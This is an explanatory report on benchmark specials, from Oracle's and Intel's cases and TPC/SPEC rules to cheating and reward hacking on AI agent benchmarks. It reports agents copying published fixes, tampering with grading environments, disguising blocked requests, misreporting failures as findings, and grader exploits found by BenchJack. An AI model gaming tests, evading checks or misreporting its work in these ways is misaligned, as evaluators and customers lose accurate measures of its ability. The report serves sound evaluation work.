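Hal Berenson, an engineer at DEC, wrote in *Re: Oracle threatens to sue Standish over an article* (1993) that several parties had searched for a violation and that the one challenge to Oracle's results had failed. He thought a ban on benchmark specials would be hard to apply because they were "in the eye of the beholder". DEC's database also had settings that helped only with certain heavy workloads. He asked how a vendor could prove that a feature was not a benchmark special, and whether one customer's testimony would be enough, or two, or ten.

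In *Discrete Transactions and benchmark cheating* (2007), Berenson recalled being incensed because DEC could not think of any real application for the option. He said DEC had pushed hard for a ban. TPC benchmarks had also inspired features in DEC's own database, some of them fairly narrow, but DEC had required each one to be useful to at least some class of real applications.

Oracle's 1997 manual *Oracle8 Tuning* did suggest a use for discrete transactions, in a program that records library loans. The program checks a book's record for reservations and adds one to the number of copies on loan. If the discrete transaction fails, the program repeats the work as an ordinary transaction. By then Oracle had also relaxed one of the original restrictions, so a discrete transaction could read and lock a record before changing it. The example makes it plausible that some customers could use the option,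 but it isn't evidence that any did.

The TPC never ruled on whether discrete transactions were a benchmark special. The failed challenge that Berenson mentioned could have tested them only against the rules of the time, which had no such category. In September 1993 the council banned benchmark specials in Clause 0.2, which took effect for TPC-A and TPC-B in June 1994. Shanley records that Oracle decided not to test discrete transactions against the ban and withdrew all its results by October.

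### Intel's compiler and xalancbmk

SPEC did rule on a similar question about how an Intel compiler handled xalancbmk, a benchmark program based on real software for converting XML documents into web pages and other formats. In 2024 SPEC added a note to more than 2,600 published results from its CPU 2017 suites. In the note, reproduced in ServeTheHome's *Impact of Intel Compiler Optimizations on SPEC CPU2017 Example*, SPEC said the compiler had used "a priori knowledge of the SPEC code and dataset" to make an optimisation with narrow applicability. SPEC would publish no more results that used the optimisation, but it left the old ones in its database for historical reference.

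Tom's Hardware's *Industry group invalidates 2,600 official Intel CPU benchmarks* traced the optimisation to compiler versions 2022.0 to 2023.0. Citing the website Phoronix, it reported that the optimisation could raise the overall integer speed score by 9%. That score is a geometric mean of ten programs, so for one program alone to raise it by 9%, that program must run about 2.4 times as fast (1.09^10). Phoronix's estimate for the separate throughput score was about 4%, which would require one program to run about 1.5 times as fast. A reader who saw only the overall score might have attributed a 4% or 9% gain to a slightly better processor.

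ServeTheHome compared an affected result with one from a newer server, whose processors had nearly the same design but higher clock speeds. The newer server was faster on nine of the ten programs and markedly slower on xalancbmk. The servers differed in other ways, so the comparison can't give the exact size of the effect, but a general difference between them is very unlikely to have slowed only that program. The newer server's compiler, version 2023.2.3, no longer contained the optimisation, so Intel had apparently removed it before SPEC added the notes.

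TechRadar's *SPEC invalidates thousands of benchmark results* reported that neither SPEC nor Intel had immediately replied to the site's requests for more information.

Computer makers such as HPE published the affected scores using Intel's compiler, and they may not have known what it did to xalancbmk. Similarly, IBM, Hewlett-Packard and DEC published results that used Oracle's discrete transactions. Likewise, a company that builds an agent harness around another developer's model can describe its own prompts and tools honestly and still publish a score that depends on benchmark-specific training it knows nothing about.

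### How the TPC and SPEC define a benchmark special

Clause 0.2 prohibits anything whose main purpose is to improve TPC results without corresponding usefulness in real applications. It covers pricing as well as technology. The TPC amended the clause in 2006. In the 2010 edition of its TPC-C specification, TPC (2010) lists questions for judging a suspect feature:

- Is it generally available, documented and supported?
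- Do restrictions limit its use outside TPC benchmarks?
- Is it poorly integrated into the larger product?
- Does it exploit the limited nature of the benchmark in a way that would not work in the environment the benchmark represents?
- Does the vendor discourage its use, or fail to promote it?
- Does it require uncommon sophistication from the customer?
- Is its price unusual?
- Do customers in that market use it, how many, and at more than one site?

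A feature can count as a benchmark special without failing every question. Reviewers weigh the answers together and decide whether a "clear preponderance" of the evidence points that way, which is a lower standard than proof beyond reasonable doubt.

Discrete transactions would probably have failed under this wording. They had severe restrictions, suited the unusually simple bank test, and required programmers to know how the database physically arranged its records. Oracle could have answered that it sold and documented the option like any other. Several satisfied customers might have changed the result, but a library example in a manual would not have been a good substitute. Materialised views would have passed nearly every question, though they exploited TPC-D's fixed list of queries. The TPC was right to change the test rather than ban the feature, because a ban would have misled buyers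 who ran the same reports every week.

SPEC's newer definition is more mechanical. SPEC (2026), whose committee includes Intel, AMD, Arm and Nvidia, released its CPU 2026 suites on 5 May 2026. The run rules define a benchmark special as a performance method tuned so narrowly to a SPEC benchmark that it does not reasonably apply to independently written, real-world code. This includes "magic numbers", which are constants chosen to suit the benchmark. SPEC then gives four tests.

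| Test | What a reviewer looks for | What it implies |
|---|---|---|
| A | The method reacts to SPEC-specific names or paths, the compiler contains parts of a benchmark's code or data, or the method needs information that only the benchmark could have supplied | Benchmark special |
| B | The method speeds up at least one piece of independent real-world code by more than 1.75%, comparing the median of ten runs with it on and ten with it off | Not a benchmark special |
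| C | The method's conditions or effects are too specific to be of use in a real program | Points towards a benchmark special |
| D | The method works on common kinds of program or on very different code, its magic numbers also suit a real program, or an open-source community compiler has adopted it | Points away from a benchmark special |

Tests A and B are meant to be objective. If a reviewer can demonstrate only one of them, that test normally decides the matter. If the reviewer can demonstrate both or neither, the committee turns to tests C and D, which SPEC admits are subjective. SPEC must also be able to inspect the source code and inputs of any program used as evidence.

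Cache blocking would pass easily because it uses no knowledge of the benchmark and speeds up other matrix programs. Intel's optimisation would fail test A, based on the facts in SPEC's ruling. The case would have been closer only if Intel had found an independent program that gained more than 1.75%.

Berenson asked how many customers a vendor would have to produce. Under test B, SPEC requires none, only one independent program that runs faster. This is easy to check, but a method could pass by making a benchmark program 2.4 times faster and an independent program only 2% faster. The TPC's phrase "corresponding applicability" suggests that the real-world benefit should be related to the gain in score, though the TPC never put a number on it.

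### Applying SPEC's tests to three agents

SPEC wrote these tests for processors and compilers, so they have to be adapted for agents. The method could be a passage in the prompt or a batch of training data. Real tasks from outside the benchmark replace independent code, and the share of tasks solved replaces speed. The three hypothetical agents below all attempt the invented benchmark of 100 repairs.

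One agent's prompt contains hints for the benchmark, including the date format that the calendar task's hidden checks expect. The format appears nowhere else, so the hint fails test A. For test B, an engineer could delete the hint and have the agent make repairs in unrelated programs, and would almost certainly find no difference. The hint is therefore a benchmark special, as anyone who can read the prompt can work out. Real agent submissions that contained answers to the tasks would fail in the same way.

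A vaguer hint is harder to judge. The developer might try 200 prompts on the benchmark and keep the best, which happens to tell the agent to run a program's existing checks before it finishes. That is sensible advice for any repair, so it could well pass test B. The search is also allowed under test A, because SPEC exempts experiments to find the best compiler settings. But a prompt can run to many pages, so it can hold far more information about a benchmark than a compiler setting can. After enough trial and error, the best prompt might contain something close to an answer sheet, even if the developer never looked at the tasks.

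Another developer trains an agent on coding tasks from thousands of programs in many languages, without considering the benchmark. This training is the equivalent of cache blocking and should improve the agent's work on other people's programs. It would pass test B if the developer could compare the model with a version trained without those tasks.

The training might still fail test A. The benchmark's faults come from open-source programs, whose developers have published the real repairs. If the training data included the calendar program's history, the model may have learned the correct three lines. On a literal reading, the method would then contain part of the benchmark. But the benchmark wasn't the only possible source of the repair, so test A is arguably met. Since the training passes test B, the decision would depend on tests C and D, and the breadth of the training would count strongly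 in the developer's favour. Accepting the training seems right, but the result on the calendar task would still be inflated, because SPEC's tests are for deciding whether a method is acceptable and can't identify which answers a model remembered.

The hardest case to classify is an agent trained on tasks that imitate the benchmark. For example, a developer might write 5,000 new repair tasks with similar programs, fault reports and hidden checks, without copying any of the real ones. Training on these tasks might raise the agent's benchmark score from 50% to 62%, but its success rate on ordinary customer repairs only from 50% to 51%.

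Test A gives no clear answer, because the developer certainly studied the benchmark but might have got everything it needed from a public description of the format. Test C looks for overly specific conditions, but a trained model contains no explicit record of the conditions under which it uses what it has learned. As with a model that has learned to recognise tests, there is no list of names to search for. Under Test D, the variety of the 5,000 repairs would count in the developer's favour, although they all share one benchmark's style.

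Test B is too easy to pass. A rise from 50% to 51% in the success rate on real work is a relative gain of 2%, above SPEC's threshold of 1.75%. The training would therefore pass, although the benchmark score rose twelve times as much.

SPEC's ten runs are also too few to measure such a small gain in an agent. Suppose the customers' repairs also number 100 and the agent has an even chance of solving each one. The medians of two sets of ten runs would then typically differ by more than two and a half points by chance, while the threshold is less than one point. Training that had no effect would pass the threshold more than a third of the time. To establish a gain of that size with 95% confidence, a tester would need about 25,000 attempts with each version of the model.

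Outsiders can't demonstrate test A without the training data, and they can't run test B without a copy of the model that skipped the training in question. When neither test can be demonstrated, SPEC's procedure passes the case to tests C and D, for which outsiders have little more evidence. If a developer refused to share evidence, a question that could have been settled objectively would become a matter of opinion.

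Clause 0.2 suits this kind of case better, because reviewers can weigh incomplete evidence and compare the size of the two gains. The developer of the imitation-trained agent could report a gain of 12 points on the benchmark and 1 point on customers' repairs. Buyers would then know not to expect a 12-point gain. Such a large difference would not prove that the developer had trained for the test, since customers' repairs might be harder to improve on for other reasons.

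## How agents and their developers gain scores without the tested skill

An agent can also get a task marked as solved without working out a repair at all, unlike the imitation-trained agent in the last example, which had become slightly better at real repairs. In the calendar task, the developer might have put the three correct lines into the agent harness, the agent might copy the published repair from the web, the model might reproduce the repair from its training data, or the grader might pass a program that still mishandles 29 February. All four cases produce the same score but need different remedies. For example, cutting off the agent's internet connection won't help if the harness already contains the answers, and a faulty grader still has to be fixed even if dishonest developers are banned.

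### Answers supplied by the agent harness

Terminal-Bench is a benchmark of command-line tasks for agents. Developers run it with their own harnesses and submit the results to a public leaderboard. A Terminal-Bench statement on the leaderboard's reliability describes four incidents involving three companies, none of them a leading model developer.

OpenBlock, which makes the agent OB-1, changed the time limits in its original submission to Terminal-Bench. The company said it had not known this was cheating, and soon resubmitted. It also stored encrypted solutions inside the agent's program file. Terminal-Bench removed OB-1 from the leaderboard, and OpenBlock apologised publicly.

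QuantFlow's agent, Pilot, uploaded each task's folder of tests while setting itself up. QuantFlow said this happened by accident when it adapted its internal testing code for the submission. Terminal-Bench removed the result and invited the company to resubmit.

ForgeCode's agent starts each task by writing itself a file of notes. In several attempts, it downloaded the solution from the internet and put it in the notes. Terminal-Bench reset the scores for those attempts to zero, and its statement includes no explanation from ForgeCode.

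Some of the inflated scores were more informative than others. An agent with extra time still has to do the work, so its score is some evidence of what it can do for a customer willing to wait. An agent that has the tests must still write a program, but it knows exactly what the grader will check. An agent with stored solutions only has to copy them out, so its score is no evidence of skill. Stored solutions are also hard to explain as an accident, because somebody had to collect and encrypt them.

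Terminal-Bench calls it cheating when the submitter alters the benchmark to its own advantage or gives the agent information about particular tasks, and reward hacking when the model exploits a loophole. An attempt that involves reward hacking gets a score of zero. ForgeCode's case is hard to classify because the company designed the note-taking step, but the model may have decided by itself to fetch a solution.

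Outsiders have since collected many more examples. Harbor, a platform for running agent benchmarks, hosts 1,000 labelled trajectories from Terminal-Bench 2 for testing cheating detectors. Of these, 469 are labelled as cheating by the harness, 373 as reward hacking by the model, and 154 as clean. Most came from the DebugML team, which published *Finding Widespread Cheating on Popular Agent Benchmarks* in 2026. These numbers don't show how common cheating is, because a collection for testing detectors needs plenty of examples of cheating. A single altered harness can also produce hundreds of bad trajectories, since the alteration affects every task run with it.

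### Models that look up the known fix

Many coding benchmarks consist of old problems from open-source projects. SWE-Bench Pro, one of the most widely reported, has 731 public tasks from 11 projects. The agent receives a description of a change and a copy of the project from before that change. It succeeds if its code passes hidden tests taken from the original change. The real solution is usually on GitHub, where such projects publish their code.

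Cursor, a company that sells an AI coding tool, checked how often agents retrieved a known fix instead of working out their own. Jain's *Reward hacking is swamping model intelligence gains* describes how Cursor had an auditing agent read 731 trajectories from Claude Opus 4.8 Max on SWE-Bench Pro. The auditor saw the task and everything the agent did, but not whether the attempt passed. It classified 63% of the successful attempts as having retrieved the fix.

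In 57% of all trajectories, the agent found the accepted change or the corrected file on the web and reproduced it almost word for word. In 9%, it found the fix in the project's version history, which came packaged with the task. (SWE-bench's maintainers have since removed the later history, but Cursor was using older copies.)

One agent apparently came to this by accident. Its task, from another benchmark, SWE-bench Multilingual, was to fix a 2019 bug in the program jq. The agent tried to reproduce the bug with the copy of jq installed on the test machine, but that copy was newer than the fix, so the bug did not appear. The agent inferred that somebody had already solved the problem and went looking for the solution. This is a mild form of evaluation awareness, and a sensible engineer might have drawn the same conclusion.

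Cursor then built a stricter harness. It removed the version history before the agent started and blocked internet access except to sites where programs download standard components. The table compares some of the scores.

| Model | Benchmark | Standard harness | Strict harness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Opus 4.8 Max | SWE-Bench Pro | 87.1% | 73.0% |
| Composer 2.5 | SWE-Bench Pro | 74.7% | 54.0% |
| Opus 4.8 Max | SWE-bench Multilingual | 91.2% | 82.0% |
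| Composer 2.5 | SWE-bench Multilingual | 79.2% | 71.6% |
| GPT-5.4 (xhigh) | SWE-bench Multilingual | 79.0% | 75.2% |
| Opus 4.6 Max | SWE-bench Multilingual | 76.3% | 76.1% |

The restrictions changed the order of the models as well as their scores. On SWE-bench Multilingual, Composer 2.5 beat Opus 4.6 by about three points in the standard harness and lost by more than four in the strict one. A buyer who relied on the standard scores would have picked the model that was worse at solving the tasks unaided.

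Copying raised Opus 4.8's SWE-Bench Pro score by much less than the 63% might suggest. The copied solutions, 63% of its successes, made up about 55 points of its original 87.1% score, but under the strict harness the score fell only 14 points, to 73.0%. This suggests the model could solve roughly three-quarters of the copied tasks without looking up the answer. Chance alone would rarely produce a drop of more than about four points on 731 tasks, so it doesn't explain the 14-point drop.

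Cursor has a commercial interest in these results. It sells its own model, Composer, and Jain uses the results to argue for tests built from private code, such as Cursor's own CursorBench. But Cursor also reported that Composer 2.5 had the largest drop of any model on SWE-Bench Pro, and Jain says the company does not treat the model's standard score there as reliable. These disclosures suggest that Cursor wasn't only trying to embarrass its competitors. The size of the drops depended on the prompts, and the model tried to find the answer more often when Cursor told it to keep working without stopping. Because Cursor ran these tests itself, readers can't tell from the figures whether the scores that Anthropic published for Opus 4.8 included copied fixes.

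Two other groups found effects of a similar size. *SWE-Bench Pro V2* (Dan, Da and colleagues, 2026), a revision of the benchmark by researchers at Scale AI and Reflection AI, reports that a leading model had copied reference solutions from GitHub on 351 tasks it solved. With GitHub blocked, the model still solved 237 of those tasks and failed 114. The paper also summarises *SWE-Bench Pro Verified*, a separate 2026 repair of the same benchmark by Zheng and colleagues, in which blocking the leaks turned 186 of one model's passes into failures and only 15 failures into passes. If these changes were only random variation between runs, about as many results should have improved as worsened.

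Jain concludes that reward hacking is far more common among newer models, although GPT models did not show the same increase. A later result doesn't fit a simple upward trend. When Dan and colleagues left the network open for Claude Opus 5, only 32 of 642 trajectories (5%) contacted a site that hosts code, and 25 of those downloaded the task's own project. In Cursor's audit, the figure for web lookups by Opus 4.8 was 57%. The prompts, the harness and some of the tasks were different, so the newer model may not be better behaved, but the figures show that a rate from one set-up is a poor guide to the rate in another.

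### When a lookup counts against the score

Looking up an existing solution is often good engineering. If the calendar program's developers had already published a fix, a customer would want the agent to use it. But customers also have bugs that nobody has fixed yet, and the benchmark is supposed to predict how well the agent will handle those.

CAISI, the US government's AI testing centre within the standards agency NIST, uses the term "solution contamination" for cases where an agent solves a task with information beyond what the testers intended and what would be available in the realistic setting. The definition applies even if the model had no bad intent and broke no instruction.

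An available answer does not always distort a score. In *Do Agent Benchmarks Measure Capability?*, Shao, Chen and colleagues (2026) separate three steps: the benchmark exposes an answer or some control over the grading, the agent uses it, and the grader gives credit for the result. An agent may open a file of answers and still write its own solution, or copy an answer and get no credit. The team applied this scheme to 2,385 trajectories from 15 benchmarks and found exposed answers and reward hacking in 67.0% of the trajectories from one benchmark, Frontier Science. In these terms, Cursor's auditor measured the use of exposed answers, and its strict harness measured the effect on the score.

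Such audits also depend on how well a model can spot a shortcut in another model's trajectory. *ImpossibleBench* (Zhong, Raghunathan and Carlini, 2025) tested this by altering the tests in ordinary coding tasks to contradict the instructions. An agent that follows the instructions must then fail, so every pass counts as a shortcut. Monitoring models caught 86% to 89% of the shortcuts in short programming exercises but only 42% to 65% in tasks based on larger projects. Today's monitors are probably better, and they should also spot an agent retrieving a published fix more easily than a subtle trick in the code.

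*ImpossibleBench* also shows that the rate of reward hacking can depend heavily on the prompt. GPT-5 took a shortcut in 92% of one set of impossible exercises with a loose prompt. When the prompt told it to stop and report any faulty test, the rate fell to 1%. A developer who tests an agent with a strict prompt but sells it with a loose one could therefore report very little reward hacking, while customers might see a lot.

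CAISI had people confirm every case of successful cheating that it reported from its own past tests, which makes false alarms unlikely. It warns that its review may have missed other cases.

### Graders that accept unfinished work

A copied fix at least repairs the program. Some graders give full marks when nothing works.

Wang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Do Androids Dream of Breaking the Game?*, built a program called BenchJack to look for such graders. It directs a coding agent to map how a benchmark runs and scores its tasks, then search the code for known kinds of flaw, and finally build a demonstration that gets the highest score it can without doing the tasks. The demonstration must follow the benchmark's official procedure and use only information and actions available to a model during a real test.

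Researchers from the University of California, Berkeley applied BenchJack to ten popular agent benchmarks. It got near-perfect scores on nine of them without solving any tasks, and scored below 90% only on AgentBench, which mixes several kinds of task. BenchJack listed 219 flaws in all and sorted them into eight classes.

Two classes of flaw contributed most to these scores. In the first, the agent and the grader share a working environment, so the agent can change something the grader relies on. In the second, the grader accepts a report that the agent could influence. If the calendar benchmark had this flaw, its grader might read "twelve checks passed" from a file without verifying that the checks had run. Other classes include answers shipped with the task, text matching so loose that a few keywords are enough to pass, and model graders that follow instructions hidden in an agent's answer.

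Patching the benchmarks often failed to secure them. After a coding agent patched them, almost all the original exploits stopped working, but BenchJack found new ones, and only four patches cut the share of vulnerable tasks by more than half. SWE-bench Verified and Terminal-Bench remained highly vulnerable. Wang, Li and colleagues blame designs that let the agent and grader share an environment, because a small patch cannot separate them. On the four better-designed benchmarks, up to three rounds of attack and repair brought the share of vulnerable tasks below 10%, and to zero on two of them.

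These results show that the benchmarks could be gamed, not that leading developers gamed them or that the leaderboard scores are false. Unlike an ordinary agent, BenchJack could study the benchmark's code and was told to avoid the real work. Saxena, Zhang and Raghunathan (2026) gave leading models only the task description and found that the models could pass 323 of 1,968 command-line tasks, or 16%, without solving them. This figure isn't directly comparable with BenchJack's because the benchmarks were different, but BenchJack's knowledge of the grader probably explains much of the difference.

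Even the 16% figure measures what models can do when asked to cheat. Researchers have to read ordinary trajectories to find out what models do unasked. When Dan and colleagues cut off the network, a few agents could not download a component the project needed, so they built a fake one. Gemini 3.8 Flash did this in three tasks, and Opus 5 and Inkling did it too. The fakes passed when the grader ran in the environment the agent had just used, but failed when it applied only the agent's submitted changes to a fresh copy of the project. On this evidence, agents do tamper with the grading environment unprompted, but much less often than BenchJack's scores might suggest.

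A known flaw also inflated at least one published score. Wang, Li and colleagues cite the coding model IQuest-Coder-V1, whose developer announced 81.4% on SWE-bench. The model had copied roughly a quarter of its correct answers from the version history. The developer may not have noticed, because the model could do this without help from the harness.

### Tasks that reject correct work

Benchmark errors can also make an agent look worse than it is. In July 2026, OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* estimated that about 30% of SWE-Bench Pro's tasks were broken. A filter picked out 286 suspicious tasks. AI agents and a researcher, who made the final decisions, confirmed 200 of them. In a separate review, experienced engineers, five to a task, counted 249. OpenAI withdrew its February 2026 recommendation of the benchmark.

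Most of the faults penalized good work, for example by testing for details that the instructions never mentioned. For 9.4% of the tasks, the engineers' most common label was that the tests checked too little, so an incomplete repair could pass. The figure was 4.1% in the AI-assisted review.

AI audits have found that similar problems are widespread. In *Automated Benchmark Auditing for AI Agents and Large Language Models*, Wang, Bianchi and colleagues (2026) had Claude Opus 4.7 inspect 34,285 tasks from 168 benchmarks. It flagged a major fault in 25.7% of the tasks. The share was 14.1% for coding benchmarks and 42.2% for safety and alignment benchmarks, the highest of the nine fields. Safety tests often rely on a model to judge complicated answers, and grading faults made up about half of their problems.

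The auditor also makes mistakes. The researchers compared the findings of an earlier model, Opus 4.6, with repairs that Terminal-Bench 2's maintainers had made independently. Opus 4.6 had found 14 of the 21 problems the maintainers repaired, and 58.3% of its findings matched one of those problems exactly. Some of its other findings may have been real faults that the maintainers missed, so at least 58.3% of its findings were correct. The 25.7% figure is therefore best taken as a rough estimate.

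When Wang, Bianchi and colleagues left out the tasks flagged as faulty, average scores rose by 9.9% on SWE-bench Verified and 9.6% on Terminal-Bench 2. That suggests the faults lower scores more than they raise them, though scores would also rise if the auditor had mistaken hard tasks for broken ones. *Who Guards the Benchmarks?* (Tu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) reported 12 faults in a scientific benchmark, and the benchmark's creators confirmed them all. One task told the agent to list drugs by a code for their chemical structure, but the grader looked for their names.

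Faulty tasks and copied fixes make each other worse. The hidden tests in SWE-Bench Pro come from the original change, so the original fix passes even when the tests check for something the instructions left out. An agent that copies the fix therefore gets credit on tasks where an agent that follows the instructions may fail.

In one *SWE-Bench Pro V2* task, for example, the agent had to make a program list the applications installed on a Mac. If an application's name was unreadable, the hidden test required "Sample", but agents that followed the instructions reported "Sample.app". Dan and colleagues ran four agent set-ups on the original task, and none passed. After they added to the instructions that the ".app" ending should be removed, all five systems they tried passed.

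Broken tasks may therefore account for some of the 14 points that Opus 4.8 lost in Cursor's strict harness. Without access to the published fix, the model might have written a correct repair that the tests rejected. Although its original score of 87.1% overstated its unaided skill, the 73.0% it scored in the strict harness may understate it.

Dan and colleagues repaired 391 of the 731 tasks and discarded 89. When they repaired instructions, a second engineer solved the task from the new text alone, and they kept the change only if that solution passed the hidden tests. Opus 5 solved 99.4% of the remaining 642 tasks with the network closed and grading done in a fresh copy. Current agents evidently don't need to copy most of these fixes to pass if the tasks are fair. But with scores this high, the benchmark can no longer separate the best agents.

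### Fixes remembered from training

A model without network access can still reproduce fixes it learned in training. The projects in SWE-Bench Pro and their fixes were public before developers trained the current models, as Dan and colleagues acknowledge. A memorized fix can look like one the model worked out itself, and the trajectory will contain no suspicious search.

OpenAI had already stopped using the older SWE-bench Verified, partly for this reason. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) called the benchmark increasingly contaminated.

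Knowing which fixes a model remembered would not show how far its score was inflated, because a strong model might have solved many of those tasks anyway, as Opus 4.8 apparently could with most of the tasks whose fixes it had copied. A direct test would need a version of the model trained without the benchmark's projects, and outsiders don't have one.

The Mac task offers a small piece of evidence in the models' favour, because they had not memorised its public fix in enough detail to pass. A model that remembered the fix precisely would have reported "Sample" from the start. The same goes for 17 other tasks, which every set-up failed until Dan and colleagues repaired the instructions.

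### How developers exclude such runs

Several developers describe checks they apply to their own results. According to Shao and colleagues, the developer of the Chinese model GLM-5.2 uses fixed rules and a model judge to filter out reward hacking in both training and evaluation.

*Yet Even Less Is Even Better For Agentic, Reasoning, and Coding LLMs* (2026) bars its agents from fetching web pages and from using two commands that display a project's history. Where the harness can't disable those commands, the developers search the trajectory afterwards and mark a successful attempt as failed if either command appears. They accept that some tasks refer to web pages the agent now can't read. Others can easily repeat such a rule, but it will fail an honest agent that looked at the history for a good reason and miss one that got the same information with a different command.

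Cursor's strict harness makes the fix harder to reach, so there is less need to interpret trajectories afterwards. Jain describes the harness's network filter as a best effort. Dan and colleagues went further and allowed connections only to the model. In one of their runs, Gemini disguised a request for outside material as traffic to the model, and the block still stopped it.

Organisations that publish other people's scores can drop a compromised test. The Decoder's *OpenAI finds roughly 30 percent of popular AI coding test is broken* reports that Artificial Analysis, a company that ranks models, removed SWE-Bench Pro from its rankings after finding that some models had copied solutions from project histories.

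NIST recommends that testers use AI tools to read agent trajectories, because spot checks by people may miss rare cheating. It also recommends that testers describe their review methods when they report results. Otherwise, readers can't tell whether a developer found few shortcuts because there were few or because its review missed them.

### A tie on benchmarks and a gap at work

Another way to test a score is to give the same models work that no automatic grader can mark. Epoch AI, a research group that studies AI progress, has done this with its own staff's tasks. In an October 2026 round, it gave six models 11 tasks, from designing graphics to drafting short research articles (Mantell and Stewart, 2026, *The Epoch Brief*). People then marked the work against lists of requirements they would apply to an employee.

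In *We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026), Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra led the October round with 65% each. That score means the work met 65% of the requirements. It doesn't mean the model could take over 65% of the job, since the requirements it missed may be the hardest. Epoch would have rejected or sent back all of the work if an employee had submitted it.

Epoch repeated the exercise in November with newer models. *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) found that none of the six models tested met the standard for employees. Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra roughly tied at the top of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines results from many benchmarks, but on the hand-graded work GPT-6.2 Astra averaged 65%, 17 points behind Fable 5.2.

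With only 11 tasks in the comparison, as in October, a single task can shift the average by at most nine points. One odd result could not explain the gap, but three or four might. All the tasks came from one employer, so a company that needs programs repaired could find the two models equally good, or prefer Astra.

The gap is not evidence that OpenAI or its model gamed the benchmarks. Hong and colleagues say that developers sometimes train models for the tests, but also that benchmarks favour work that is easy to grade. One of GPT-6 Astra's failures in October was of a kind such benchmarks rarely cover. When asked to run a pilot experiment on other models, Astra set their output limit too low, so 22% of the runs returned no answer. It then reported the missing answers as an important finding about those models' abilities.

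## Run rules: what may be tuned, how often a test is run and which run counts

A benchmark score can mislead even when the tasks are fair, the grader is sound and the agent does its own work. The tester may have chosen different settings for each task, or run the whole test ten times and published the best result. SPEC's run rules for processors address both practices, and most of those rules have a counterpart for agents.

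### Base and peak settings

A compiler has many options, and the combination that makes one program fastest may slow another down. Hardware vendors tuned these options so heavily for SPEC's 1992 suites that SPEC added baseline rules to limit what it called "esoteric compiler technology".

Under SPEC's current rules, a tester who wants a base result must use the same compiler and the same options, in the same order, for all programs in a suite that are written in the same language. For a peak result, the tester may choose options for each program separately. Base also excludes options that make the compiler assume something about a program without checking it, because the program may crash if the assumption is false. SPEC intends base to show the speed available to someone who cares about performance but does not want to spend time tuning individual programs.

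Tech Monitor reported that SPEC first planned to make vendors report a base result with every peak result, based on a Hewlett-Packard proposal. SPEC then softened the plan to require only that vendors make base results available. At the end of that year, the newsletter Benchpress looked for vendors that had given base results in press releases or product material since July 1, and said it had come across none, according to Tech Monitor.

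Base results became compulsory with the 1995 suites. SPEC also limited them to four compiler options, not counting any that a program needed in order to run, according to *What's New for the CPU95 Benchmarks*. SPEC admitted that the number was arbitrary, but wanted to discourage long, obscure lists of options. A vendor may still advertise a peak result alone outside SPEC's website, but must supply the base result on request.

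For the invented benchmark of 100 repairs, a base result would use one prompt, one set of tools and one step limit for every task, in the agent harness that customers get. A peak result might use a special prompt for the calendar program. A customer with a single large program might well write such a prompt, so the peak score is useful too, but only next to the base score. Judging by what vendors did when base results were optional, agent developers would probably leave out the lower base score unless a benchmark's rules required it.

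### Tuning on tasks that do not count

Some compilers can use a trial run to optimize a program. The tester builds the program, runs it to record which parts run most, and builds it again using that record. If the trial used the same input as the timed run, the compiler could adapt the program to that one input. SPEC therefore supplies a separate training input, which is the only one testers may use for trial runs, and it allows such runs only for peak results. Testers also may not use compiler options that contain the names of a benchmark's files, variables or subroutines, which prevents them from singling out one routine.

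The equivalent rule for agents is to develop the agent on some tasks and score it on others. The harness would also have to treat every task alike, without a list of project names that trigger particular hints. SPEC lets testers try many compiler options on the scored programs, but agent developers should not search for the best prompt on the scored tasks, because a long prompt can end up containing answers.

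ARC Prize, the nonprofit behind the ARC-AGI puzzle benchmarks, publishes some tasks for development and keeps others back for scoring. When outsiders submit a system for verification, ARC Prize accepts the score only if the results on the two sets differ by no more than 10 percentage points for ARC-AGI-1, 3 for ARC-AGI-2 and 15 for ARC-AGI-3. This check is weakest for ARC-AGI-3, where the public tasks are harder than the private ones. Tuning a system to the public tasks would at first narrow the difference and make the system look more trustworthy.

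### Ten runs and one published score

Before 1995, a vendor could time a program repeatedly and report the best time. SPEC described this as quoting the "one-in-a-hundred case where everything lines up just right". Its tools now take the median of three runs or the slower of two. All the runs behind a result must also come from a single launch of the tools, so a tester can't combine different programs' best times from separate launches.

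The same choice matters more for agents because their scores vary more. Suppose a benchmark has 500 tasks and an agent solves each with probability 0.6, independently of the others. Its score will average 60%, with a standard error of √(0.6 × 0.4 ÷ 500), or about 2.2 percentage points. On average, the highest of ten such scores is 1.54 standard errors above the mean, and the lower of two is 0.56 below it. The table shows the average score the developer would publish under different rules.

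| What the developer publishes | Average published score |
|---|---|
| One run, chosen in advance | 60.0% |
| Median of three runs | 60.0% |
| Lower of two runs | 58.8% |
| Best of ten runs | 63.4% |
| Share of tasks solved in at least one of two attempts | 84.0% |

A developer who publishes the best of ten runs gains 3.4 points without improving the agent, which could easily put it ahead of a slightly better agent whose developer ran the test once. Publishing the median of three runs removes this bias and cuts the standard error to about 1.5 points. Publishing the lower of two reduces the score by 1.2 points on average, which is fair because the developer pays for two runs instead of three.

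These figures assume that all tasks are equally hard for the agent. If it solved half of them with probability 0.9 and the other half with probability 0.3, its average would still be 60%, but the standard error would fall to 1.7 points and the best of ten runs would average about 62.7%. If it always solved 300 tasks and never solved the other 200, every run would score exactly 60%, so picking the best run would not raise the score.

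The number of attempts at each task needs its own rule, as the last row of the table shows. Giving the agent a second attempt at every task it failed raises the score by 24 points, seven times the gain from choosing among ten complete runs. A score based on several attempts can be legitimate if the developer labels it, and it is relevant to customers who can tell a good repair from a bad one, for example by running their own checks. For customers who would have to trust the first answer, the relevant figure is the single-attempt score of 60%.

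A median also offers little protection if a developer repeats the whole three-run procedure ten times and publishes the best median, which would average about 62%. This hardly matters for processors, whose times vary little, but a rule for agents would have to cover every complete run since the developer settled on the configuration. The developer could announce in advance which run will count, or publish every run's score.

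### The best of 27 variants

A developer can also select among models instead of runs. *The Leaderboard Illusion* (2025), a study led by a team at the AI company Cohere, examined Chatbot Arena, which ranks models by people's votes between two anonymous answers. Its operators let some developers test unreleased variants privately and choose which one to make public. The study counted 27 private variants that Meta tested before releasing Llama 4.

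If 27 variants were equally good, the best measured score among them would on average exceed their true score by about two standard errors. The operators replied that all developers could test models before release, and that a developer who submitted more variants was not being unfair to the others. They also said they published a score only for the model the developer released. Finally, they objected that the researchers had simulated equally good variants, when in reality some were better than others.

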